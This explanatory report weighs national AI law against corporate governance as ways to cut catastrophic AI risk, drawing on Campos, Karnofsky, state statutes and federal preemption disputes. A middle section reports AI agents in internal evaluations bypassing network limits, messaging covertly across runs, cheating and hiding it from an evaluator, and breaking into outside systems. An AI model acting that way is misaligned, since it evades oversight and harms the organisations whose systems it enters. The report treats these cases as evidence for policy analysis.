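# National AI policy and corporate governance as routes to reducing catastrophic risk

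## The two routes to safety and how to compare them

AI governance is the work of shaping the rules, institutions and habits under which people build and use AI systems. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's literature, lists many parties that can influence the outcome, from chip suppliers and standards bodies to the media and the public. Arguments about the largest risks mostly focus on two of them, the few companies that train the most capable systems and the governments with legal authority over those companies. Anyone with a single career or budget to devote to lowering the risks has to decide how much of it to direct at each, and people who share the same view of the danger disagree about the answer.

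The disagreement took roughly its present form in forum and blog posts in 2022 and 2023. Siméon Campos's *AGI Timelines in Governance* (posted as simeon_c, 2022) advised people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches humans across most intellectual work) before 2030 to favour work on companies over work on national policy. Two months later, Holden Karnofsky's *How major governments can help with the most important century* (2023) urged governments to be wary of acting too early.

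### What counts as a catastrophe

In this report, catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Such harm could come from misuse, for example if a person with modest training got expert-level help from a model in making a pathogen and released it. It could also happen without anyone intending it, for example if a model running inside its developer's own systems deceived the staff who monitor it and kept pursuing an aim they never gave it, until they could no longer shut it down.

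Lawmakers have begun to write both cases into statute. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Illinois followed in 2026 with a bill, SB 315. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists incidents that developers would have to report under the bill. They include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

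The legal threshold for catastrophic risk is much lower than the one in the first sentence of this discussion. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois use a virtually identical definition. A serious factory explosion could do as much harm. Campos and Karnofsky were worried about something far worse, and a law that works well against disasters of this size won't necessarily do much against larger ones.

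### National policy and corporate governance

National policy covers a country's laws, regulations and executive actions. In this report, it also includes US state laws because they bind the same companies. The three state laws just mentioned apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says this covers "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world".

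A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Legislators use computation to define the category because it is easier to measure than capability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only a handful of models exceeded the computation threshold around the time Illinois legislated. Analysts cited by Crowell & Moring project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover models that are far from the frontier.

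Because the states acted before Congress did, a federal law could also remove protections by preempting, or displacing, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The issue returned a year later with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In its original form, the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Trahan has since called for "floor preemption". This would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and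 colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes at the start of December.

Corporate governance is how an AI company makes decisions and constrains itself, and people use the term in two senses. Lawyers usually mean the company's legal structure, which includes the charter that fixes its purpose, the board that appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and the shareholders who usually elect the board and want a return on their money. People who work on AI safety more often mean operating rules. The main document containing these rules is the safety framework, a published policy that sets out the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities (the developer Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP). Operating rules also determine who inside the company has the authority to stop a training run or hold back a release.

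Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments. The company promises that if a model gains a specified capability, specified safeguards must be in place, and that it will delay if they are not. For example, it might promise that once a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it won't release the model until outside testers have tried and failed to get the instructions from it. This requires a test that detects the capability, a definition of the safeguard written before anyone argues over whether it is good enough, and someone willing to delay a launch. The company's legal structure then determines whether that person keeps their job. A charter that speaks of benefiting humanity does little unless someone has written the specific rule, and even then the rule will last only about as long as the board and chief executive support it.

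In practice the two routes overlap. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains, but it doesn't list capabilities that are too dangerous to release. Companies therefore set the thresholds in a document the state requires. Illinois lets a developer rewrite its framework but requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The routes differ in who can release a company from a rule. A company can amend a promise it made to itself but not a statute, though it can lobby against the statute, sue, or break it and pay the fine.

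### Five levels of national measure

"National policy" can mean anything from a reporting form to a power to halt training, so people arguing about it may have different measures in mind. It helps to sort the measures by how much the government does, starting with the least.

1. Refrain from harm. The government avoids making matters worse. Karnofsky's first suggestion was of this kind: take no premature action, and in particular do not ramp up research into making AI systems more capable.
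2. Gather information. Officials find out what models can do without ordering anyone to change them. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes for this, which CeSIA's *National Governance* describes as bodies that test models, do research and pass on what they learn. The British institute and the US government both probed the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
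3. Require disclosure. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework.
4. Require independent verification. From 2028 Illinois will make large developers hire an outside auditor every year, who checks their compliance with the act and their internal controls for it (Skadden describes the duty as unique among the three states).
5. Hold the power to stop training or release. On 12 June 2026 a US government directive led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, offline for every customer.

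The June directive shows why the fifth level needs care. Citing national security, officials used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone. It had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Full access returned at the end of the month, with Anthropic promising to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments but objected to how this was done. It wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and said it had received no specific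 details of the concern. The European Union has taken a more usual approach. According to CeSIA, its AI Act lets a standing body, the AI Office, demand information, evaluate models and order corrective measures, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Nor do governments climb the levels in order. Washington reached for the fifth some six weeks before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act.

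Campos predicted that national policy would have no *strong* positive effects before 2030, and in a footnote he gave an example of a strong measure: "Constrain labs to airgap and box their SOTA models while they train them". Airgapping a computer cuts it off from outside networks, boxing a model confines it to an environment it cannot act beyond, and SOTA means "state of the art". A strong measure, then, is a rule that constrains how companies train frontier models or use them internally. By that standard, a government can exercise the fifth level of power without taking a strong measure. The June directive took two finished models away from customers and, based on nationality, from some of Anthropic's staff, but it did not affect how the company trains models. This gap matters most for loss of control, since a model can escape its developer's oversight before it has any customers. An audit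 law, one level down, could be a strong measure if it required isolation during training and the auditors checked for it.

### Three questions in place of one

Comparing the two routes requires a theory of change for each, meaning the chain of steps by which an action is supposed to lower risk. On the government side, an advocate gets the issue onto the agenda, officials draft a proposal, legislators pass it, an agency enforces it, companies comply, and their new conduct makes a catastrophe less likely. The chain on the company side looks shorter. An employee or adviser persuades the managers, they adopt a rule, the company keeps the rule despite a launch deadline and a rival's release, and that company's model turns out to be the dangerous one. Long chains can easily fail even when each step is likely to succeed. If each of six steps has an 80% chance of succeeding given the ones before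 it, all six succeed only about 26% of the time.

Tractability is how much progress a given amount of additional effort would produce. Neglectedness is how little effort and money already go into a problem, relative to its importance. Neglected work is often more tractable because the first people in a field take the best opportunities, but a field can also be empty because there is nothing useful to do in it. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with an effort and what would have happened without it. A campaigner for an excellent bill that would have passed anyway has almost no counterfactual impact, and the same is true of a safety researcher who takes a post that an equally good candidate would have filled.

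"Which route is better?" can then mean three things: which would reduce risk more if it succeeded, which is more likely to succeed, or where one more person or dollar would make more difference. Let R be the share of catastrophic risk that a route would remove if it succeeded, p the chance that it succeeds, and Δp the amount by which one more person raises that chance. The first question compares R, the second compares p, and the third compares R × Δp. The answers can differ, as these invented figures show.

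| | Risk removed if it works (R) | Chance that it works (p) | Rise in that chance from one more person (Δp) | Risk removed by that person (R × Δp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law | 40% | 10% | 0.01 points | 0.004 points |
| Company practice | 10% | 50% | 0.02 points | 0.002 points |

In the table, company practice is five times as likely to succeed as law, and an extra person raises its chances by twice as much. Its total expected benefit is also larger, at 5% of the risk against 4%. Yet the extra person does twice as much good by working on the law. Company practice would be the better choice if that person raised the law's chances by less than half as much as the table assumes. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so we can't use the table to choose between the routes in practice. But it does show that a strong law being unlikely isn't enough to make working on it a poor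 use of effort.

The calculation leaves out a lot. Success comes in degrees, R can be negative if a badly made law does damage, and Δp can be negative if a clumsy campaign hardens the opposition. The calculation also ignores timing. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates the probability of each date for AGI from leverage, the impact a strategy would have if that date proved right. Someone might think AGI before 2030 fairly unlikely and still plan for it because effort would matter more in that case, or might think it likely and plan for a later date because effort would matter more then.

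People who have considered this hold roughly four views. Campos would put corporate governance first. Karnofsky thought that governments should, at least for the time being, mainly avoid doing harm. Others hold that only binding law can work, and still others that company practice matters mainly because it becomes law. They are not all answering the same question. The case for binding law rests mostly on R, while the case for companies rests on p and on where people are scarce. Anyone who thinks that company practice becomes law would dispute the table itself, because on that view effort spent in the second row also raises the chances in the first.

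## The case for putting corporate governance first

People who would put corporate governance first argue mainly that companies can act sooner than governments. If dangerous systems arrive within a few years, the people who will decide how to train and guard them already work at a handful of companies and can change a procedure this week. A legislature that starts today has to pass a law, fund an agency and wait for the agency's rules before it affects the same decisions. Proponents would therefore direct effort to the companies first, even if a good law would remove more of the risk.

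Campos made this argument in the post he published as simeon_c on 19 December 2022. Amber Dawn Ace drafted it from his explanations, and he rewrote part of her draft. He was answering the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had argued that the right actions are mostly the same whether AGI comes early or late. Campos thought a difference of more than a couple of years could change which actions are best, so he compared a world in which AGI arrives before 2030 with one in which it arrives later, and put a probability on each of his claims.

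### The argument from short timelines

Campos estimated that if AGI comes before 2030, there is an 85% chance that an organisation already trying to build it will succeed first. Training very large models depends on code libraries and tricks that a company accumulates over years, and he doubted that a newcomer could catch up in time. He counted fewer than 15 companies in the running and thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the most likely to succeed. Start-ups founded by people who had led teams at those two laboratories were a partial exception, though he expected most to lack the money and computing power. The ranking mattered to him because OpenAI and DeepMind had teams working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and leaders who had made commitments to safety, while Meta and Amazon seemed less interested in safety.

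His next premise, to which he gave a 70% probability, is that national policy would have no strong positive effects in this period. "Strong" still means on the scale of forced isolation during training. Advocates first have to raise awareness and shift public opinion, and politicians take notice only once their constituents care. He thought that most important policies would need the US government, and that a large enough shift in American opinion would probably take more than seven years.

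An early copy of the post by simeon_c (Campos) lacks the word "positive" in the heading of this premise. The addition matters because Campos thought governments could have strong bad effects. He advised, with 60% confidence, against publicising AGI risk to the general public if timelines are short, because officials who learned how powerful AGI would be might join the race to build it. By that reasoning, a public campaign, the usual way to win a strong law, is itself dangerous.

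From these premises Campos concluded that people should focus on corporate governance, and he attached a figure of 75% to this conclusion. He explained in a footnote that this is the likelihood that the strategy is more promising if AGI comes before 2030 than if it comes after, not the chance that work on companies succeeds or that it beats work on policy. He reasoned that later there will be more companies, and governments will be in the race too, so changing the culture of a few firms will achieve less.

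Campos's claims do not establish which route is better. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of work on companies is worth 4 units if AGI comes early and 2 if it comes late, while a year of work on policy is worth 5 if it comes early and 9 if it comes late. Company work is then more promising under short timelines than under long ones, as Campos claimed, and working with governments is more promising under long timelines than under short ones, as he claimed with 65% confidence. Yet policy is the better choice in both cases. Misha Yagudin made a related complaint in the comments that readers would benefit from an estimate of how much larger the returns are, which Campos did not give.

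Campos compared the two routes directly only in the comments, where he said that corporate governance seemed to him "significantly more tractable and neglected". He gave no number for this judgement, and it doesn't follow from the percentages in the post.

### What readers disputed

Some readers took the post as advice to give up on national policy. Campos replied that he only meant a shift of emphasis, because too many people were working on policy and too few on companies, which would leave the field badly placed if AGI came early. Seth Baum and Jonas Schuett had made a similar case earlier. According to the research institute GCRI, they argued that communities concerned with long-term AI issues had relatively neglected corporate governance, although there were tractable ways to improve it. Another reader of Campos's post thought that too few people were working on national policy as a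 way to improve the less responsible companies. Campos asked whether anyone had a map of who was working on what, and the reader knew of no good one, so neither had a count of the people working on each route to support his claim.

Readers also doubted that governments would stay on the sidelines. One pointed out that policy could change quickly if AI systems suddenly became better at acting on their own, or if people noticed one trying to seize power. Unless the final stage of development took only weeks, governments would matter a great deal just before AGI, and having people in position to advise them would be essential. Haydn Belfield compared AI with cyber weapons. Private contractors and criminals develop many of these weapons, but states fund, regulate and direct much of the work, which people in the late 1990s had not expected.

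Campos answered that a 30% chance of strong effects was already high, given how many things had to go right. In his rough model of politics, legislators can do ambitious things on issues that nobody is watching. Once an issue attracts attention, they do the least that will satisfy voters and the main interests, and he expected AI to attract attention. This model fits poorly with his post, where he wrote that the US government would probably act on extinction-level risks only with strong public support. If attention produces weak laws, the best chance of a strong law may be quiet work with officials, which doesn't require seven years of changing public opinion.

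Campos conceded more about the harm that governments could do. He asked Belfield how likely it was that, by 2030, some government would spend over $1 billion in a year on a joint project with a laboratory to speed up AGI research. If Belfield thought this more likely than not, Campos would lean towards keeping a significant share of resources in policy, at least to stop Britain and the United States from making very bad moves. Belfield expected such partnerships once AI came close to a large leap in capability, but he thought that leap unlikely by 2030, so their disagreement about governments was partly about timelines.

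The most damaging objection, from one reader, is that companies don't usually adopt costly controls just because activists ask nicely. They adopt them when a powerful state makes the controls a condition of selling in its market, or backs them with fines and prison. The reader thought asking might work on a well-funded laboratory for as long as it doesn't need to make a profit, but not on an average start-up. Campos called these good points and agreed that smaller start-ups could be worrying if AGI requires only more computing power. If the objection is right, work on companies can succeed only where a measure is cheap or the people in charge already want it.

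A reader posting as alexrjl objected to planning around a single date. People are uncertain about when AGI will arrive, so they should think in terms of a probability distribution over many years. Moving the middle of that distribution by two years changes the chance of AGI by any particular date by only a few percentage points, which is a weak reason to switch from one route to the other. Campos agreed that large funders should hedge across the whole distribution, but he thought this was too demanding for individuals, who would do better to pick a year by which they want to have solved their part of the problem. That is sensible advice for a career, but how many people the field should move from policy to companies still depends on the whole distribution.

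Long policy cycles can also be a reason to start sooner. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments cannot wait until transformative AI exists, because they will need years to build institutions capable of governing it. They accept Campos's premise that policymaking is slow but give the opposite advice. Which advice is better depends on how many years remain before transformative AI arrives and whether a half-built agency would be of any use by then.

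### Reasons that hold on any timeline

Much of the case for putting corporate governance first would hold even if AGI were decades away. One reason is that companies see problems first. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions and passed messages between runs that were meant to be separate. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered any of this, because the agents were running in internal tests.

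Companies can also act on what they see without waiting for new powers. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. But companies may not understand the information they have. OpenAI's engineers did not understand the wider significance of the traffic until an audit in July. When the company rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, the agents made a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

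Even CeSIA, which wants binding rules and considers national frameworks essential, accepts that companies can often adopt voluntary measures before regulation is in place. It adds that companies may lack the incentive to account for harm to everyone else and the legitimacy to make decisions that affect whole populations.

Corporate governance also involves a small number of people. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety frameworks, few enough that an adviser can realistically get to know many of the people who write and apply these frameworks. Campos argued that each researcher at a leading laboratory who starts to take the risks seriously increases the work on alignment, reduces the work on raw capability and, if the laboratory is the first to build AGI, makes that AGI more likely to be safe.

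### The levers

Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum identified nine types of actors who can improve how companies govern AI. They found that the best results often come when several of these actors work together, as Schuett summarises in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. For example, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and other companies stopped supplying facial recognition technology to police in 2020 because of the combined efforts of nonprofits, the public, governments and the companies' own managers.

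Inside a company, the board usually has the most formal power. It chooses the chief executive and can take on narrower duties, such as reading a safety case before each major launch. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes it, an independent party reviews it, and the board or a regulator uses it to make the decision. Nuclear power and aviation already work this way. But a board can lose a fight with the executive it oversees. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, and the company rehired him within days. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, recount that the company then reconfigured the board and that Altman later returned to it.

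Managers can also give named people the authority to stop work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks whether a company has a designated owner for every key risk, a management risk committee that meets regularly, and set rules for deciding whether to go ahead. Under one of the frameworks it covers, a committee of four senior officers, including the company's top lawyer, reviews risk assessments and safety protocols. That company also commits to pausing further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required security level.

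Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which someone inside the company must have the power to stop training or deployment, where today they might only recommend it. At a rocket launch, a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown, and any worker on Toyota's assembly lines can stop the factory without being punished. The company should also name the person, give the date on which the power took effect, and show that somebody has used it or tested it in front of independent observers. A laboratory could publish all this next week without anyone else's agreement. Publishing it would not slow development, though, and Rosenbacke and colleagues present it only as a first step towards contracts and eventually law.

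Employees have leverage because frontier developers depend on their skills. Employees can object, refuse a task, resign or speak publicly. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that, without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Employees who resign use up their leverage. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and no longer has a say in what the company does. His former colleague Evan Hubinger stayed and said publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

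Customers, investors and insurers can apply outside pressure. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) studied these roles for the research organisation RAND in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*. They reviewed the literature, interviewed practitioners and observed five tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis. They recommend that frontier developers and cloud providers set up separate AI risk teams, create formal routes for escalating concerns, and document safety cases. Smaller firms that only use AI could begin with a responsible executive, a list of the AI systems in use, and a procedure for people to override them.

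Markets could then reward developers who do this well. Large customers could put safety requirements into their purchasing contracts, and investors and insurers could examine a developer's risk management before investing or offering cover. Industry consortia could turn the same requirements into common standards. Cibralic and colleagues also make recommendations for unions, philanthropies and community organisations, but these mostly concern jobs and public trust and bear less directly on catastrophic risk.

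The RAND team chose actions that are feasible under existing law and market conditions, but these actions may not reduce the risk by much. A customer's contract normally covers the product the customer buys, not a model that the developer keeps for its own use. No insurer could pay for harm on the scale of mass death, so premiums would tend to reflect smaller accidents. Investors may push for speed instead of safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and they argue that commitments of this size are a bet on moving fast. *Beyond Regulation*, a commentary on the RAND study, agrees that waiting for federal legislation would fail, but argues that the study relies too much on voluntary governance and on the firms that deploy AI.

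### What has to stay true

The position assumes that there will still be only a few leading companies. Campos thought more than 50 could be competing by 2030, which is why he tied his advice to short timelines. METR's list of twelve companies includes no Chinese developer, so Western advisers can already reach only part of the field.

How much the growing number of AI companies matters depends on the kind of catastrophe. If the main danger is that the first AGI escapes control, it may be enough to influence the two or three companies that could build it. But if the danger is a model that helps someone make a pathogen, the risk depends on the least careful company with a capable enough model, and persuading the leading companies only delays the risk until the others catch up.

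The leaders also have to stay willing, even when safety means losing money or falling behind in the race. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company can slow only its own pace, so one that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access on the same level as employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. But at most laboratories, an outsider who disagrees can warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Whether companies keep more demanding promises than this has to be judged from their record.

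According to his profile on the OECD's AI site, *Siméon Campos*, Campos founded SaferAI, which rates how well leading AI companies manage risk, and worked as a technical expert for international and European standards bodies. In 2023 he criticised the companies' new safety frameworks for falling short of ordinary risk management. He wanted the companies to call the frameworks voluntary commitments, to admit that nobody could show they were sufficient to prevent catastrophe, and to publish alongside them the measures that would be sufficient, so that regulators could impose those measures.

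## The case that governments should mainly avoid doing harm

Campos expected little good from governments before 2030 but thought they could do serious harm, for example by joining the race to build AGI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, expressed a similar worry in *How major governments can help with the most important century*, published on 24 February 2023. He expected governments to matter a great deal eventually, perhaps by setting standards for AI systems and monitoring whether companies met them. But most of the ways they could get involved at the time made him nervous.

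### Ignorance, stickiness and competition

Karnofsky thought people still knew very little about the situations in which the most important decisions would arise. Anyone writing a rule in 2023 had to guess which capabilities would turn out to be dangerous and who would have them. He also thought governments are "stickier" than companies, meaning they find it much harder to drop rules and processes that no longer make sense. A company can rewrite its safety framework in weeks, without having to assemble the new majority that a legislature needs to repeal a law.

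Together these points make a case for waiting, but its strength depends on how likely the legislature is to still be able to act later. Suppose, for illustration, that a proposed rule has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Passing it now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units on average. A legislature that waits until it knows more will pass the rule only if it is good, which is worth 6 units on average if it can still act by then. If the chance that it can still act is s, waiting is worth 6s, so waiting is better whenever s is above one third.

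Suppose half the time the legislature would repeal a bad rule before it did any damage. Passing the rule now is then worth 4, and waiting is better only if s is above two thirds. The case for waiting is therefore weaker if the opportunity to act might disappear, or if rules are easy to undo, for instance because they expire unless legislators renew them. It is weaker still if a catastrophe could happen during the wait, which the calculation ignores.

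Karnofsky's remaining worry was about how governments think. *How to make the best of the most important century?*, an earlier post on his blog Cold Takes, described two frames for thinking about AI powerful enough to automate scientific and technological progress. In the caution frame, the worst outcomes come from developing such systems too fast or too recklessly, so countries and companies should build trust, slow down and coordinate. In the competition frame, the most important question is who develops them first. The two frames often imply opposite actions. For example, someone worried about a rival country would want the government to spend more on AI research, while someone worried about haste would want it to spend less.

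He sympathized with both frames but expected people to overrate competition by default, and he thought governments were already far too focused on it. He acknowledged that this concern also applies to companies, so it is a better reason to be nervous about government involvement than to trust companies more.

### What he asked governments to do

Karnofsky said he didn't have many tangible suggestions for governments. Those he had came in roughly this order:

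1. Avoid premature action, including any expansion of research into making AI more capable.
2. Recruit and train people who understand the highest-stakes risks and can weigh caution against competition.
3. Avoid putting terrible people in power, which is partly up to voters.
4. Gather intelligence on how capable other countries' AI systems are.
5. Fund alignment research through bodies such as the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA, which together spend more than $10 billion a year.
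6. Keep options open for later monitoring and regulation.
7. Build relationships with leading AI researchers and organisations, so that officials can handle a crisis more smoothly.
8. Encourage investment in information security, and help companies with it.

The fourth was his top suggestion for concrete action. If another country were close to deploying a dangerous system, a government would need to know. If none were, knowing that could prevent a paranoid race. But the same intelligence could start a race if it reached officials who already saw AI as a contest.

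Most of this list goes well beyond restraint. Hiring experts, collecting intelligence and funding research all take money and staff. On security, Karnofsky even suggested that governments could *enforce* strong protection at key AI companies. Enforcing strict enough security would be a strong measure in Campos's sense, or close to one. So Karnofsky's disagreement with people who want binding rules was partly about which rules should come first.

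### The sceptics' objections

Other people distrust AI regulation for reasons that have little to do with the competition frame, such as regulatory capture, in which regulated firms come to control the regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain their own regulation and shape it to benefit themselves. Each firm has a lot at stake and will pay to lobby, while each member of the public loses too little to notice. A barrier that keeps out new competitors is one of the most valuable things an industry can get from the state.

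AI regulation looks vulnerable to capture by the leading developers. A licensing system that required a large compliance department would cost a leading developer very little relative to its revenue, but it could keep a start-up out of the market. The leading developers also employ many of the people who understand the technology best, so a regulator would depend on them for advice about what is dangerous and what is feasible.

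The state laws passed so far don't fit the pattern of regulatory capture very well. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with large revenues, which spares the start-ups that a captured law would burden. Stigler's reasoning also applies to deregulation. Firms that benefit from having no rules have as much reason to lobby as firms that benefit from a barrier to entry, and an industry can lobby for a weak national rule that displaces stricter state ones.

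In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as something humanlike and compare it to earlier general technologies. They argue that drastic interventions meant to control a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal in this sense. They want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty and to rely on resilience to deal with catastrophic risks.

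Kapoor developed the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). He contrasts resilience, which spreads defences across society, with nonproliferation, which keeps capable models in few hands. Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If a government allows only three companies to hold models that could help design a pathogen, and someone steals one, the policy fails everywhere at once. A society that had also made laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA and improved its detection of outbreaks would still have some protection.

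Stephen Downes, a commentator on technology and education, quotes Kapoor's three objections to extraordinary interventions. Such interventions tend to restrict activity because of anticipated harms that nobody has demonstrated, they limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and they bypass the normal processes of governance. Sceptics also commonly object that keeping models in few hands concentrates power. A government that decides which three companies may hold the most capable models also gains a great deal of leverage over them.

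Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they see as the median outcome and haven't tried to put probabilities on it. But a policy on catastrophic risk has to deal with outcomes that are less likely than the median and much worse. Resilience also helps more against some dangers than others. DNA screening works whichever model a would-be attacker used, but it doesn't protect against a model inside its developer's own systems that deceives the staff monitoring it. The best opportunity to stop that deception is at the developer.

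Their position still allows for government action on AI. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell points out that the argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Resilience also takes a lot of government work. Kapoor says governments have neglected it because it requires better ordinary policymaking, which is difficult for a sclerotic federal government, while restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to justify.

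### Washington against the states

If governments should above all avoid doing harm, they can be judged by what they have done. Critics of the US government often point to its attempts to stop states from regulating AI. The broadest was a proposed ten-year moratorium, which the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

Supporters of the moratorium argued that a company selling one model across the country shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. They have a point, because a developer may find it easiest to build for the strictest state, whose voters then set the rule for everyone else. Someone who shares Karnofsky's worry about stickiness might also not want states to pass many laws based on guesses. But he wanted governments to keep their options open, and a ban lasting until 2035 would have been hard to reverse and would itself have rested on a guess that states would not need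 to act. California, New York and Illinois all enacted their frontier AI laws after the vote, and the moratorium would probably have blocked all three.

President Trump returned to the issue on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one put pressure on states through lawsuits and federal funding. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws would lose access to part of their remaining federal broadband funding, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its law.

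The order gives three reasons for this. The first is that a patchwork of state rules makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The second is that some states require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and the order suggests that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination may force models to give false results. The third is that some state laws regulate conduct outside the state. The complaint about bias has little to do with laws like California's, which mainly make developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. But the order also told the Secretary to look for disclosure requirements that might violate the constitutional right to free speech, which could cover those laws.

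The order also called for national legislation to replace conflicting state laws, an approach that Congress took up in 2026 with the preemption clause of the FRONTIER Act. The order barred the officials drafting the proposal from including child safety, data centre infrastructure or states' own purchases of AI among the areas to preempt. Catastrophic risk was not among these exceptions, though the order left room for additions. The administration intended to act against the states without waiting for the national standard. This is the hardest part to defend as caution, since it could remove existing protections before anything replaced them.

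In February 2026 the White House wrote to legislators in Utah, a Republican state, to oppose HB 286, an AI transparency bill. The letter can be defended on the same grounds as the order, since another state law would add to the patchwork that the President wanted Congress to replace. The letter had no legal force, but legislators had a reason to take it seriously because the administration had just told its agencies to reconsider grants to states with AI laws it disliked.

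The order seems to support Karnofsky's worry about the competition frame. It describes the United States as being "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and makes global dominance in AI the aim of national policy. It doesn't mention the possibility that a powerful AI system could endanger everyone at once.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the government also penalised a company for limits it had placed on its own product. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The usage policy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department still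 granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

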